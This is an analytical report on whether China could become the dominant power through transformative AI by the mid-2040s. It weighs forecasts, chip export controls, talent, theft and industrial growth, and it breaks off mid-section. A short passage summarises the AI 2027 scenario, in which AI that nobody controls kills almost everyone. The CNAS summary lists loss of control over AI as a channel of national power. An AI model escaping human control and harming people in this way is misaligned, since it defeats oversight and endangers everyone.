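# Whether China could become the dominant power through transformative AI by the mid-2040s

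## The question, its terms and the forecasts it depends on

Transformative AI, which nobody has built yet, is artificial intelligence that would change the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. China has the world's second-largest economy at market exchange rates, its largest manufacturing sector and the only AI industry that comes close to the American one. If transformative AI arrives within about twenty years, China might become more powerful than any other state, and its political system might change in the process. Analysts disagree about both. Some expect American computing power to keep China behind, some expect China's factories and power stations to put it ahead, and others doubt that a lead in AI would make any country dominant.

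### Four conditions

AI will make China the dominant power by the mid-2040s only if transformative AI arrives by about 2046, China leads in it or catches up with whoever does, and China turns that position into economic and military strength. The probability of all three is the product of their individual probabilities, as long as each step is judged on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened. The overall outcome can therefore be unlikely even if each step is plausible. For example, probabilities of 60%, 40% and 50%, chosen only to show the arithmetic, multiply to 12%.

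The remaining political condition is that the party-state, meaning the Chinese Communist Party and the government, army and courts it directs, survives the upheaval, though it will probably change as it does. This condition does not work well as a fourth number in the multiplication, because it can raise or lower each of the other three. The party may help China catch up faster by ordering banks and provinces to back Chinese chips, or slow it down by frightening founders and researchers into leaving. A government that fears losing control could even hold back AI development, which could make transformative AI less likely to arrive by the mid-2040s. If the party fell, China might still become dominant, under rulers nobody can now predict.

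### Transformative AI, AGI and the two explosions

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, set out the term "transformative AI" for Open Philanthropy, an American grant-making foundation. His rough definition is the comparison with the industrial revolution (or the agricultural one). Since that leaves a lot to judgement, he added a more detailed test, which AI can pass in any of three ways:

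- It can do everything that human scientists do, unaided, in developing some technology that then drives a transition of that size.
- It can do the work that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or more than half of all wages, at roughly what people cost.
- An AI technology such as surveillance or autonomous weapons can itself be the main driver of the transition.

Other writers use "transformative" for much smaller changes. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) distinguishes three levels. "Narrowly transformative" AI permanently changes one domain, as nuclear weapons changed war. Plain "transformative" AI changes most parts of life, as electricity did. "Radically transformative" AI brings change on the scale of the industrial revolution. In this report, "transformative AI" means that top level, so an economist who compares AI with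 electricity is making a weaker claim.

They observe that past changes of the top kind seem to have come from clusters of technologies rather than any single one, which suggests that one brilliant model would not be enough for China to bring about another. They also point out that governments with enough money can already build mass surveillance systems, and that this could permanently change how authoritarian states suppress dissent. AI could therefore alter Chinese politics even if transformative AI never comes.

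Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive work. The term describes what a system can do, while "transformative" describes what happens to the world, and either could come without the other. AI that sped up a few branches of science might transform the economy and still fail at much of what an office worker does. AGI that cost too much to run, or that regulators kept out of hospitals, might transform little for years. Forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, expect the world economy to grow by a median of 7.4% a year five years after AGI, with the middle half of the forecast running from 3.4% to 11.6%. The world economy now grows by about 3% a year. At the bottom of that range AGI would hardly show in the statistics, and at the top output would double every six or seven years. (Only 35 people had answered, so this is a thin crowd.)

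Much of the argument about speed concerns two feedback loops. In an intelligence explosion, which the British mathematician I. J. Good described in 1965, AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does better research. This loop runs mostly inside data centres. In an industrial explosion, AI-directed robots and factories build more robots and factories, which requires metal, land and electricity.

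### Leading, outweighing and being beyond challenge

People often confuse three outcomes. A country can lead in AI, meaning that its companies have the best models or its economy uses them most. It can be the dominant power, meaning that it is stronger economically and militarily than any other state and can set terms that other large powers must accept. Or it can have a decisive strategic advantage, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term in *Superintelligence* (2014) for a lead large enough to allow complete world domination.

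Between 1945 and 1949 the United States was the dominant power, with by far the largest economy and the only nuclear weapons, but it still could not make the Soviet Union leave Eastern Europe. China could likewise become the dominant power without any prospect of ruling the world. It could also lead in AI and not become the dominant power.

*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, examines how a lead in AI could turn into national power. A state that built AGI first would gain nothing until it applied it to valuable tasks at lower cost than other means. CNAS lists five channels through which AGI could affect national power: economic growth, influence over information, new military capabilities, loss of control over the AI, and political after-effects. Loss of control would reduce the leading state's power.

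Technological diffusion, the spread of a technology from the country that invented it to others, erodes that country's lead. Adoption, the spread of a technology through a country's firms, services and households, is how the country turns a lead into output.

### Compute, training and open weights

A current AI model is a program that uses a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, to turn an input, such as a question, into an output. The numbers start out random. During training, a computer runs the model on huge amounts of text, measures the error in its predictions, and adjusts every number slightly to reduce that error. It repeats this until the predictions are good. Developers then train the model further on tasks that a computer can score, such as mathematics and programming.

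All this takes compute, which means computing capacity, mostly in the form of specialised chips. Developers need compute to train a model and also whenever somebody uses it. So a country short of chips might train an excellent model but be unable to run it for a whole economy. Most of the best AI chips come from Nvidia, an American company, which has them made in Taiwan. Export controls are the American and allied restrictions, in force since October 2022, on selling advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China.

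A trained model's weights fit on a few disks. A company can keep them secret and sell access to the model, as the leading American companies mostly do, or publish them, as many Chinese companies do. A model with published weights is called open-weight, and anyone can download it and run it on their own chips. Even without the weights, a rival can ask a strong model questions and train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. Open weights and distillation both help a follower keep up, but neither supplies it with chips. In this report, the model gap is the number of months by which the best Chinese models trail the best American ones in measured capability.

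### Authoritarian and totalitarian rule

Authoritarian rule excludes political competition but leaves parts of social and economic life alone. Totalitarian rule seeks to control all social life through one ideology, mass mobilisation and pervasive coercion. In political science, the distinction comes largely from Juan Linz, who thought that Franco's Spain, where he had grown up, fitted neither democracy nor the model of Hitler's and Stalin's states.

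In *Totalitarian and Authoritarian Regimes* (1975), Linz gave three criteria for totalitarian rule. There is a single centre of power, and any other organisations owe their existence to it. The rulers use an exclusive ideology to justify and steer what they do. And the regime wants citizens to take an active part through the party and its mass organisations. Under authoritarian rule, churches, businesses or the army keep some independence, the leaders share a loose outlook more than a doctrine, and they are content if citizens stay quiet. Their power has unwritten limits that most people can predict.

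Linz did not count terror among his criteria. The coercion in the definition above comes from an older list by Carl Friedrich and Zbigniew Brzezinski, in *Totalitarian Dictatorship and Autocracy* (1956), which has six features:

- an official ideology that covers all of life
- a single mass party, usually under one man
- terror by a secret police
- a monopoly of mass communication
- a monopoly of weapons
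- central direction of the economy

China's large private sector sits badly with the last of these, whatever one concludes about the rest.

Some scholars would drop the word "totalitarian" altogether, partly because Western governments found it convenient during the Cold War to put the Soviet Union in one class with Nazi Germany. They also object that the model handles change poorly, since it gave little reason to expect the thaw after Stalin's death. The most damaging objection came from historians such as Sheila Fitzpatrick, who studied Soviet society from below and found people evading, bargaining with and using the state at every level. On this view, the rulers wanted total control but never had it. That is a good reason to define totalitarian rule by what it seeks, as above, but it leaves open whether AI could give rulers the means of control that Stalin's police lacked.

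### A short chronology

- July 2017: China's State Council, the cabinet, publishes a national AI plan, with the aim of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.
- October 2022: the United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to China. Japan and the Netherlands follow with controls on tools in 2023.
- January 2025: DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, releases DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model that comes close to the best American reasoning model then on sale.
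- August 2025: the State Council launches AI Plus, a programme to spread AI through industry, services and government, with targets for 2027, 2030 and 2035.
- March 2026: the National People's Congress approves the 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, which carries AI Plus across the economy.
- November 2026: Nvidia, which had already stopped selling AI chips to China, halts shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia after Washington tightens its rules, according to a report by The Verge that AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) relays.

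### When it might arrive

The shortest forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, a small American group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario of runaway AI progress. Since August 2026 the group has stated that its dates assume work goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government or company slowing it down.

The AI Futures Project forecasts when AI will reach certain milestones in AI research. One is the "automated coder", an AI that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than lose. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. A stronger milestone is the "superhuman AI researcher", an AI that a company would rather use on its own than have the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected the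 fastest progress of the group, gave even odds that it would arrive before 2029. By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all thought it likely to arrive in 2027 (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work better than top experts would exist before 2028.

They changed their forecasts mainly because of a report by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. METR had estimated that the American company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself accounted for some 80% of the speed-up. Kokotajlo's own model had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration that large by then. Lifland and colleagues also ran several simple extrapolations, which gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. Several of the methods rely on the same company's figures, which makes their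 agreement less impressive, and the group warned that it had published in a hurry and might have made errors. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time* (2026), accepts the direction of the update but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also distinguishes between when a capability exists and when it changes the physical world, and the mid-2040s question depends on the second.

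*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a Forecasting Research Institute survey from April and May, gives much later dates. (Superforecasters are people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments.) It defines AGI as a system that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times their cost. Respondents forecast the year in which most of the panel will agree that such a system exists. The median expert gave an 80% chance of that before 2100 and, if it happens, a median year of 2050, with a quarter of the probability before 2039. The superforecasters' median year was 2047. Interpolating between the experts' 2039 and 2050 dates and allowing for the 80% gives very roughly a one-in-three chance by 2046.

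The panel also answered a question closer to transformative AI, using a ten-level scale by the American statistician Nate Silver on which electricity is an 8, agriculture a 9 and the rise of humans a 10. Experts gave AI a 24% chance of being at level 9 by 2040 and an 11% chance of being at level 10, for a total of 35% at level 9 or above. Their other answers imply a much lower chance, about 20%, of AGI by around that date. Perhaps they agree with Karnofsky that AI can transform the world without matching people at everything, or perhaps their survey answers are inconsistent.

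Metaculus falls in between. Its "general AI" must pass a long Turing test in which judges try to identify it as the machine, assemble a complicated model car, and do well on tests of knowledge and programming. In late October 2026, the median forecast was November 2030.

| Forecast | What has to exist | Central estimate | Against a 2046 limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, if nobody slows down | 35–65% before 2028 | Far inside |
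| Metaculus, October 2026 | A general AI that passes set tests, robotics included | November 2030 (middle half: March 2028 to October 2036) | Inside, with the whole middle half |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, spring 2026 | AGI, by agreement of most of the panel | 2047, if before 2100 | Just outside |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, spring 2026 | The same | 2050 (middle half: 2039 to 2065), if before 2100 | Median outside, earliest quarter inside |
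| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, spring 2026 | Impact on the scale of agriculture or greater | 35% by 2040 | Inside |

None of these groups has a record that settles the matter. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, found that all five kinds of experts it covered had shortened their estimates in recent years and that none looked especially reliable. The panel seems to expect progress later than it happens. Its experts predicted that the best AI at the end of 2026 would complete software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours, with an 80% success rate, and a model had already reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed in May. But some forecasts have been too early. The Decoder once reported a Metaculus estimate of January 2026 for a weaker form of general AI, about 25 years earlier than forecasters there had expected in 2020. That date has passed,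 and the estimate is now September 2027. The median on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) was April 2030 in February 2025 and is now seven months later.

The panel's forecast implies about a one in three chance of AGI by 2046. The other two forecasts imply that it is more likely than not, and probably much more likely than that. Even if AGI arrived by then, transformation would still have to follow.

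### What the date changes

If AGI comes in 2027 or 2028, the chips that will determine who gets there first already exist or are on order. The AI Futures Project considers 12% a reasonable guess for China's share of compute, and two years is too short to build a chip industry. An intelligence explosion would increase China's disadvantage, since a gap of some months could widen before it closed. The size of that effect is very uncertain. The Metaculus crowd expects 28 months between weak AGI and superintelligence, with a middle 50% range of about eight months to almost ten years. Theft could reduce China's disadvantage. Lifland and colleagues think that China could probably steal the training recipe for a superhuman AI researcher, and maybe the weights too, though it would still need chips to run what it stole.

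If AGI comes in the 2040s, today's chips will be obsolete, and the outcome will depend on what each country has built in the meantime. China will have about fifteen years to make its own chips, add power stations and fill its factories with robots. The delay also has drawbacks for China, because its workforce will be shrinking throughout and the United States can build too.

In a mixed case, which the Metaculus dates suggest, AGI arrives around 2030 but transforms the economy only years later. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone note that technologies such as electricity tend to raise productivity only after many complementary inventions. One country could then reach AGI first while another is the first to rebuild its industry around it.

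The arrival date also matters for the political condition. Xi Jinping, who has led the party since 2012, was born in 1953. He could well be in charge if transformative AI arrives in 2028, but he would turn 93 in 2046. If it arrives that late, a successor would almost certainly be in charge, and the party would have come through at least one handover of power.

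## The case that American computing power keeps China behind

Most of the people who think American computing power will keep China behind also expect AGI soon, and their argument needs both beliefs. It has four steps:

1. Progress in AI depends above all on compute.
2. The best AI chips come from a supply chain that the United States and its allies control.
3. AI will take over AI research before China can build a replacement for that chain.
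4. Whoever automates AI research first then pulls away from everyone else.

The fullest version of this argument is *Why America Wins*, the AI Futures Project's follow-up to *AI 2027*. In the *AI 2027* scenario, China trails the United States by three to six months through 2028 and never quite catches up. Many readers thought this underrated China's researchers, power supply and companies. The group replied that compute is the deciding factor.

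### Who has the chips

TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, depends on American and allied equipment. The hardest machine to replace prints circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML has built one.

The AI Futures Project estimated that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips, China about 15% and everyone else 10%. It expected these shares to last through 2027, even with continued smuggling and more Chinese production. Chinese companies were reportedly spending a quarter as much as American ones on AI chips in 2025, and sanctions made their compute perhaps 60% more expensive. On those figures, China was adding about a sixth as much compute as the United States, when it already had about a fifth as much.

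America's fivefold advantage in compute can amount to only a few months' lead because its chips are spread over many companies, and the best model depends on how much compute a single project can use. Google had about 15% of the world's advanced compute (not all of it for AI), OpenAI had 5–10%, and DeepSeek had barely 1%. The AI Futures Project assumes that China, with 15% of the world's compute, pools 10% in one national project, while American companies keep competing and the largest reaches 15–20%.

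| Assumption | Largest American project | Largest Chinese project | American advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody pools (Google and DeepSeek) | 15% of world compute | 1% | 15 times |
| Only China pools | 15–20% | 10% | 1.5 to 2 times |
| Both countries pool two-thirds | 50% | 10% | 5 times |

The middle row is the group's deliberately cautious forecast. The last row applies the same two-thirds to the United States.

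Scott Alexander's rule of thumb is that ten times the compute is worth a lead of one to two years (Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*). If each further tenfold advantage adds the same amount of time, an advantage of 1.5 to 2 times is worth two to seven months. The lead in *AI 2027* is about that long, but this is not independent evidence, because Alexander helped write the scenario.

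### Why more researchers might not make up for fewer chips

China has four times America's population and produces twice as many doctorates in science and engineering. Better algorithms can make up for a shortage of chips, so a large enough research workforce might let China catch up. The AI Futures Project gives three reasons to doubt this. First, algorithmic secrets leak so fast that neither country can stay far ahead. Second, if either country has better algorithms, it is probably the United States, because Western models from around the same time as DeepSeek-R1 seem to have offered better performance for their price. Third, researchers need compute to test their ideas, so extra researchers would not have enough of it to run their experiments.

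If compute stayed fixed, a research workforce a thousand times larger, with every member as good as the best human, would make algorithmic progress only about 25 times faster. The group writes that a Chinese talent advantage of two to four times "barely even registers" by comparison.

Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) explain the figure of 25 in *Takeoff Forecast*. They imagine AI researchers that are 30 times as fast as a company's staff and 30 times as numerous, and so can do roughly a thousand times as much work.

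- **Speed.** A person who thinks 30 times faster has a thirtieth of the compute for each hour of thought. Six AI safety researchers, in an informal poll, guessed that they would work at 60% of their normal speed with a tenth of the compute (the median answer). Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40% for leading AI companies, and extrapolated to 22% for a thirtieth. Thirty times 22% is about 7.
- **Numbers.** Having 30 times as many researchers multiplies progress by about 3. They got this by brainstorming what the extra labour could do.
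- **Quality.** Making everyone as good as the best researcher adds a factor of 2.5, based on the answers of eight friends who work or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.
- **Sameness.** Copies of one AI share its blind spots, which multiplies the total by something between 0.28 and 0.95.

The product is 26, with a 90% interval from 8 to 139. A second method, based on interviews with five current or former employees of AI companies, gave 24. A third gave 417, which Kokotajlo and Lifland set aside because it felt too high. They acknowledge that the forecast relies on intuition. Still, a lot depends on the figure of 25, and it is a guess based on a few dozen other guesses.

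Even if the number is right, it does not support the conclusion about China. If each doubling of the workforce speeds up research by the same proportion, and a thousandfold increase makes it 25 times as fast, then two to four times the talent makes it 1.4 to 1.9 times as fast. Counting only the effect of having more people (30 times the people for 3 times the progress), the range is 1.25 to 1.6. By the same poll-based figures, halving a project's compute slows its research by about a quarter. If China pooled its chips and had half the compute of the American leader, twice the talent would nearly cancel that slowdown and four times would more than cancel it. Neither would be enough if the American leader had five times China's compute.

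A weaker argument remains. AI development needs compute for both experiments and the final training run, and more researchers help only with the experiments. *AI 2027* attributes about half of past progress to more compute. China's talent advantage is also hypothetical. America recruits researchers from all over the world, and the AI Futures Project assumed this advantage only for the sake of argument, because it was not sure which country had the stronger pool.

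This argument is in some tension with the group's other views. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* describes the scenario's answer to the objection that a shortage of compute would prevent an intelligence explosion: smarter researchers use compute more efficiently. The case against China therefore needs a limit that very good AI researchers can overcome but a very large number of human researchers cannot. Such a limit is possible, but nobody has measured it. Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* illustrates what a 2,500-fold speed-up over human researchers would require: AI would have to choose experiments ten times better, learn five times more from each, avoid the bugs that spoil half of them, and run each on a twenty-fifth of the compute. Any one of these improvements would be a remarkable achievement.

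### How a few months could matter

Kokotajlo and Lifland forecast that algorithmic progress will be 5 times faster with AI that matches the best human programmers, 25 times faster with AI that matches the best researchers, and 250 times faster with AI that is much better than those researchers. Their median estimate of the time from the first of these stages to superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task, is about a year. When the leader's algorithmic progress is 25 times faster, a three-month lead equals more than six years of progress at the old rate.

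However, the follower goes through the same acceleration three months later. A lead that short makes a country dominant only if it can do something decisive in those three months. The forecast is also extremely uncertain. If a superhuman programmer arrives in March 2027, the 80% interval for superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that such a lead would be decisive in war. He compared it to the Gulf War of 1991, in which an American-led coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's won a ground war in 100 hours. The war killed 292 coalition troops and 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis. Aschenbrenner thought a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could have the same effect, even against a nuclear power, and that a lead of only months might be enough if the intelligence explosion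 was fast.

But he did not think chips would secure that lead. China could already make 7-nanometre chips, the same generation as Nvidia's older A100, and he considered them good enough. He expected electricity and construction to be the main limits on the largest data centres, and thought China could outdo the United States in both. America's better algorithms might help as much as a computing cluster 10 or even 100 times larger, but he expected China to steal them unless American companies became far more secure. He wrote to urge the United States to protect its lead, and would have found *Why America Wins* complacent.

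He did leave one question open, which was how many 7-nanometre chips China could produce. So far the answer has favoured the United States.

### Anthropic's forecast for 2028

The most prominent recent backing for this argument comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Its *2028* (2026) cites a projection, based on company plans, that the Chinese firm Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It argues that more computing power leads to better algorithms, because a company with more chips can run more experiments, and that this effect will strengthen as AI does more of the research.

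In the paper's first scenario, Washington tightens controls on chips and chipmaking tools and stops Chinese companies from copying American models, and the United States is 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028 with a growing lead. In the second, Washington does not act, and China is only a few months behind and may gain more from AI by adopting it faster and selling it more cheaply. The larger lead therefore depends on policy, and Anthropic claims only that it "may be possible" to lock it in. Another estimate in the paper is that the United States would have about 11 times China's compute after tighter controls. By Alexander's rule of thumb, that is also worth a lead of one to two years.

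Export policy seems to make a very large difference. Astral Codex Ten reports projections by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, of how much compute each country would add in 2026. The United States would add 31 times as much as China with no smuggling, 10 times as much with smuggling at the usual rate, and only about twice as much with direct sales of advanced chips to China.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument. It competes with Chinese companies and accuses them of distilling its models without permission. It asks for laws against the practice, tighter limits on their chips and government help in exporting American AI. This doesn't make its figures wrong, but the Huawei comparison leaves out the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. It also leaves out the foreign chips that Chinese companies buy, smuggle or rent abroad, which Anthropic itself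 says help keep China close.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, criticized the paper in *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in ChinAI. He points out that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in January 2025 that transformative AI would arrive in 2026 or 2027, and that the company now says 2028. Ding says he has heard since 2017 that AGI is two years away. If AI takes a decade or more to affect national power, he argues, export controls look much worse, because China will use the time to build a chip industry that no foreign government can restrict. Alexander answers that China wants to make its own chips anyway and would use American ones in the meantime.

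Ding is right that the date has moved, but a delay of a year or so matters little to a forecast for the mid-2040s. His doubt about self-improving AI would matter more if it held up. He cites an OpenAI team of three engineers who had AI write all the code for a product and for a time spent every Friday cleaning up after it. This shows that people have to reorganise their work around AI, but it is little evidence about AI that can do the reorganising itself.

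### Theft, leaks and a war over Taiwan

China could narrow the American lead by stealing a finished model. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which Chinese spies do this in February 2027, taking the weights of an AI that triples the speed of algorithmic progress. Lifland explained in an interview (Filan, 2026, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*) that the theft moves China from well behind to a few months behind. China does not take the lead because its national project has half the compute of the leading American company and so improves the stolen model more slowly.

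That reply assumes that the Americans do not slow down. Aschenbrenner thought that they might need to stop for six months to make superhuman AI safe, and that a less cautious China could overtake them with a stolen model. A lead of three to six months leaves no room for such a pause. *AI 2027* makes this dilemma the turning point of its story, and neither of its two endings is a plain American victory. In one, AI that nobody controls kills almost everyone. In the other, the United States makes a deal with China, whose AI is not under its makers' control.

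Ideas leak between AI companies because they learn from each other's papers and products and hire each other's staff. The AI Futures Project thinks this is why all the big companies are within about a year of each other. It dismisses China's talent as an advantage because it argues that leaks cancel any lead in algorithms and leave compute as the deciding factor. But leaks also make it harder for the United States to pull away. The group expects both countries to tighten security, though not completely, because researchers would quit if they were confined to a military base without phones.

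Recent experience suggests that leaks matter a lot. If Google had 15 times DeepSeek's compute, the rule of thumb would put DeepSeek one to two years behind. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* puts the best Chinese models behind by "several months or more". The comparison is rough, because Google does not spend all its compute on one model and other Chinese companies are richer than DeepSeek. Still, America's chips seem to have given it a smaller lead than the rule implies. Anthropic blames distillation, smuggling and Chinese use of data centres in Southeast Asia. If it is right, the lead should grow once Washington closes those routes. The November 2026 halt to Nvidia's shipments to four countries in the region will be an early test.

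A war over Taiwan could break the chip supply chain. One reader of *Why America Wins* was surprised that the scenario did not include a Chinese invasion in 2025 or 2026, after which "all bets would be off". In *AI 2027*, Chinese party leaders discuss a blockade or an invasion, and both sides move forces around the island, but no war follows. If a war destroyed TSMC's factories, each country would have to rely on the chips it already had and those it could make elsewhere. If an intelligence explosion were a year away, America's existing stock would still be several times larger than China's. Over ten years, existing chips would matter little, and whoever rebuilt production faster would have the advantage.

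### How the 2025 forecasts have done

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that AI had progressed at about 65% of the predicted pace on quantitative measures. Compute grew mostly on schedule. The group did not grade its forecasts about China, but later evidence bears on several of them.

| Forecast from 2025 | Evidence by late 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| China has about 12% of AI compute in mid-2026 | About 11%, measured by power use | Held |
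| The US has about five times China's compute through 2027 | Nearer eight times, on the group's newer assumptions | American advantage probably larger |
| The best Chinese models are about six months behind in mid-2026 | Several months or more | Roughly held |
| The leading American company is 3–9 months ahead of its rivals | 0–2 months | Missed |
| Beijing begins to nationalise AI research in mid-2026 | No sign of it that spring | Probably missed |

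Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a set of scenarios about Europe, takes the 11% from the research group Epoch AI. Chinese chips generally do less computing per watt, so China's share of actual computing is probably lower. An earlier version of the forecast reports that the AI Futures Project now assumes 87% for the United States and 11% for China in 2026. These figures may use different categories from the 75% and 15%, so it is uncertain whether America's advantage has grown as it appears to have.

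The AI Futures Project's missed forecast about nationalisation matters most for this argument. Chan (2026), of the Brookings Institution, testified to Congress in April that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI and want AI as a general tool for industry and services. In May, Anthropic still described separate Chinese companies, each training its own models. Without a national project, the largest Chinese developer has far less compute than the group assumed, yet China is about as close to the United States as it predicted, so its explanation for the gap looks at least partly wrong. The group did not forecast the theft of model weights until February 2027.

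### If the intelligence explosion comes in the 2030s

The AI Futures Project accepts that its case depends on when the intelligence explosion happens. If it does not come until the 2030s, the project writes, "China will be in a strong position". It thinks China could make large numbers of its own chips in the early 2030s if export controls are enforced as poorly as they were in 2025. Strict enforcement, extended to equipment and components, could delay that to the late 2030s. China's advantage in electricity would also matter more by then. In *A 2032 Takeoff Story*, a scenario where the explosion comes later, China is 15 years behind in the machines that print chips, and works much harder on them once it realises how far behind it is.

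The group's dates have moved towards that decade and back again. Its February 2026 review implied that AI would go from fully automating coding to superintelligence between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The AI Futures Project's later scenario, *AI 2040*, puts superintelligence in 2030 unless the American and Chinese governments agree to delay it. By November, Lifland and colleagues again thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027.

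The AI Futures Project estimates that weak enforcement would give the United States a slight lead in 2027 that shrinks to almost nothing by 2030, while strict enforcement would preserve a strong lead to 2035 and beyond. Neither estimate shows that the United States would still have an advantage in chips in the mid-2040s. To keep China from becoming dominant by then, the United States would have to turn its temporary lead into a more lasting advantage, such as military superiority or an economy that grows much faster than China's.

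## The case that a slower, physical transformation favours China

To turn a lead in AI into lasting power, the United States would have to build power stations, factories and weapons. China has the world's largest manufacturing sector, so it might lose the race to AGI and still win the industrial race that follows. People who hold this view can accept most of the argument that computing power favours the United States. They disagree with its proponents about what happens once AI can do most cognitive work, especially how long the physical economy then takes to change.

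Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, give the fullest account of that period, though they call it a rough research note. Both work at Forethought, a small research group that studies the transition to very capable AI. They expect the industrial explosion to start after the intelligence explosion, because physical tasks are more varied than the tasks of AI research and there is much less data on how people do them. They also expect it to be slower, because a company that has trained a powerful model can run millions of copies straight away, whereas the inventor of a perfect humanoid robot would need years to make a million. AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less, and robots perhaps every one to four years.

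### From AI foremen to robot factories

In the first of their three stages, AI directs human labour. Workers wear cameras and microphones, and AI gives each of them advice as they work, looks for improvements to the whole factory and coordinates large projects. This needs no new robots, so it could begin early. Davidson and Hadshar estimate the gain in physical output by multiplying three factors:

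- **Better workers, about 2 times.** A worker three standard deviations above the average in the same firm (better than about 99.9% of colleagues) produces 1.6 to 1.9 times as much as the average. AI might bring everyone to that level.
- **Better-run firms, about 3 times.** Firms two standard deviations above the average are 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive.
- **More manual workers, about 2 times.** People whose office jobs AI has taken over move into physical work.

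The product is 12, which they round to 10. The shorter online version of *The Industrial Explosion* puts this gain "within a few years".

A tenfold increase seems too high. The factors overlap, since good workers are part of what makes some firms productive. Making ten times as many goods would take far more steel and electricity, which good advice to workers cannot supply. The third factor would also be smaller in China, where more people already do physical work.

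In the second stage, robots replace the human workers, so the supply of workers no longer limits growth. A network of factories, rather than any single robot, could reproduce itself by making parts for machines that make parts for other machines. Many of the first robots might be humanoid, because most equipment is designed for human bodies, but specialised machines would probably replace them.

The third stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build a wide range of structures. Small organisms generally reproduce faster than large ones. Some bacteria populations double in hours, fruit flies in days and rats in about six weeks. From this, Davidson and Hadshar conclude that the number of machines might eventually double in days or weeks. The evidence is weak, as they partly admit, because these organisms only reproduce themselves and cannot build things like power stations. If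 they are right, though, the number of factories a country has today would soon stop mattering.

### How fast robots could build robots

The world's stock of robots last took six years to double. Using two methods, Davidson and Hadshar tentatively estimate that it could double in about one year with today's hardware, if there were plenty of AI to run it.

One estimate compares what factories produce with what they are worth. American manufacturing added about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022, using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. If all that output had been new buildings and equipment, the stock would have doubled in about two years. Better management by AI might make the doubling two to four times faster.

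The other method is to estimate how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night and was twice as productive as the average worker would do $240,000 worth of work a year. If it cost $100,000 to make, it would pay for itself in five months. But that price assumes that existing factories make the robots. Building new factories quickly would cost much more, which raises the estimate to one to two years. Free AI engineers might then halve the cost and bring the estimate back to about a year. Davidson and Hadshar put less weight on this method, and at the end of the same appendix they give the doubling time as "a few years", so one year is near the fast end of what they believe.

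*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), by Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), gives a more detailed calculation. Binder combined data on each industry's equipment with the American government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from all the others. He used them to calculate how fast an economy could grow if machines did all the work and all its output went into expanding it. Assuming no new technology, he found that output would double in about a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction time. In *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3*, he let production methods adapt to cheap robot labour, and the doubling time fell to between four and eight months.

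The agreement between Binder and the Forethought paper is weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources would be, because Binder was one of the people who suggested the first method to Davidson and Hadshar. Binder and the paper also both rely on American data.

Binder expects overall production to take several years to double after AGI arrives, because today's economy makes few robots and the machine tools for making more are scarce. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. If AGI came in 2030, there would be time for many doublings by 2046, but if it came in 2040, there would be time for only about two, and the power stations and factories each country had at the start would still matter a great deal.

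### Why China might build faster

In Forethought's January 2026 podcast episode *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher William MacAskill discussed why authoritarian regimes might have a structural advantage in an industrial explosion, and whether such a regime could lose the race to AGI but still win the race for industrial dominance. Applied to China, the argument has four parts.

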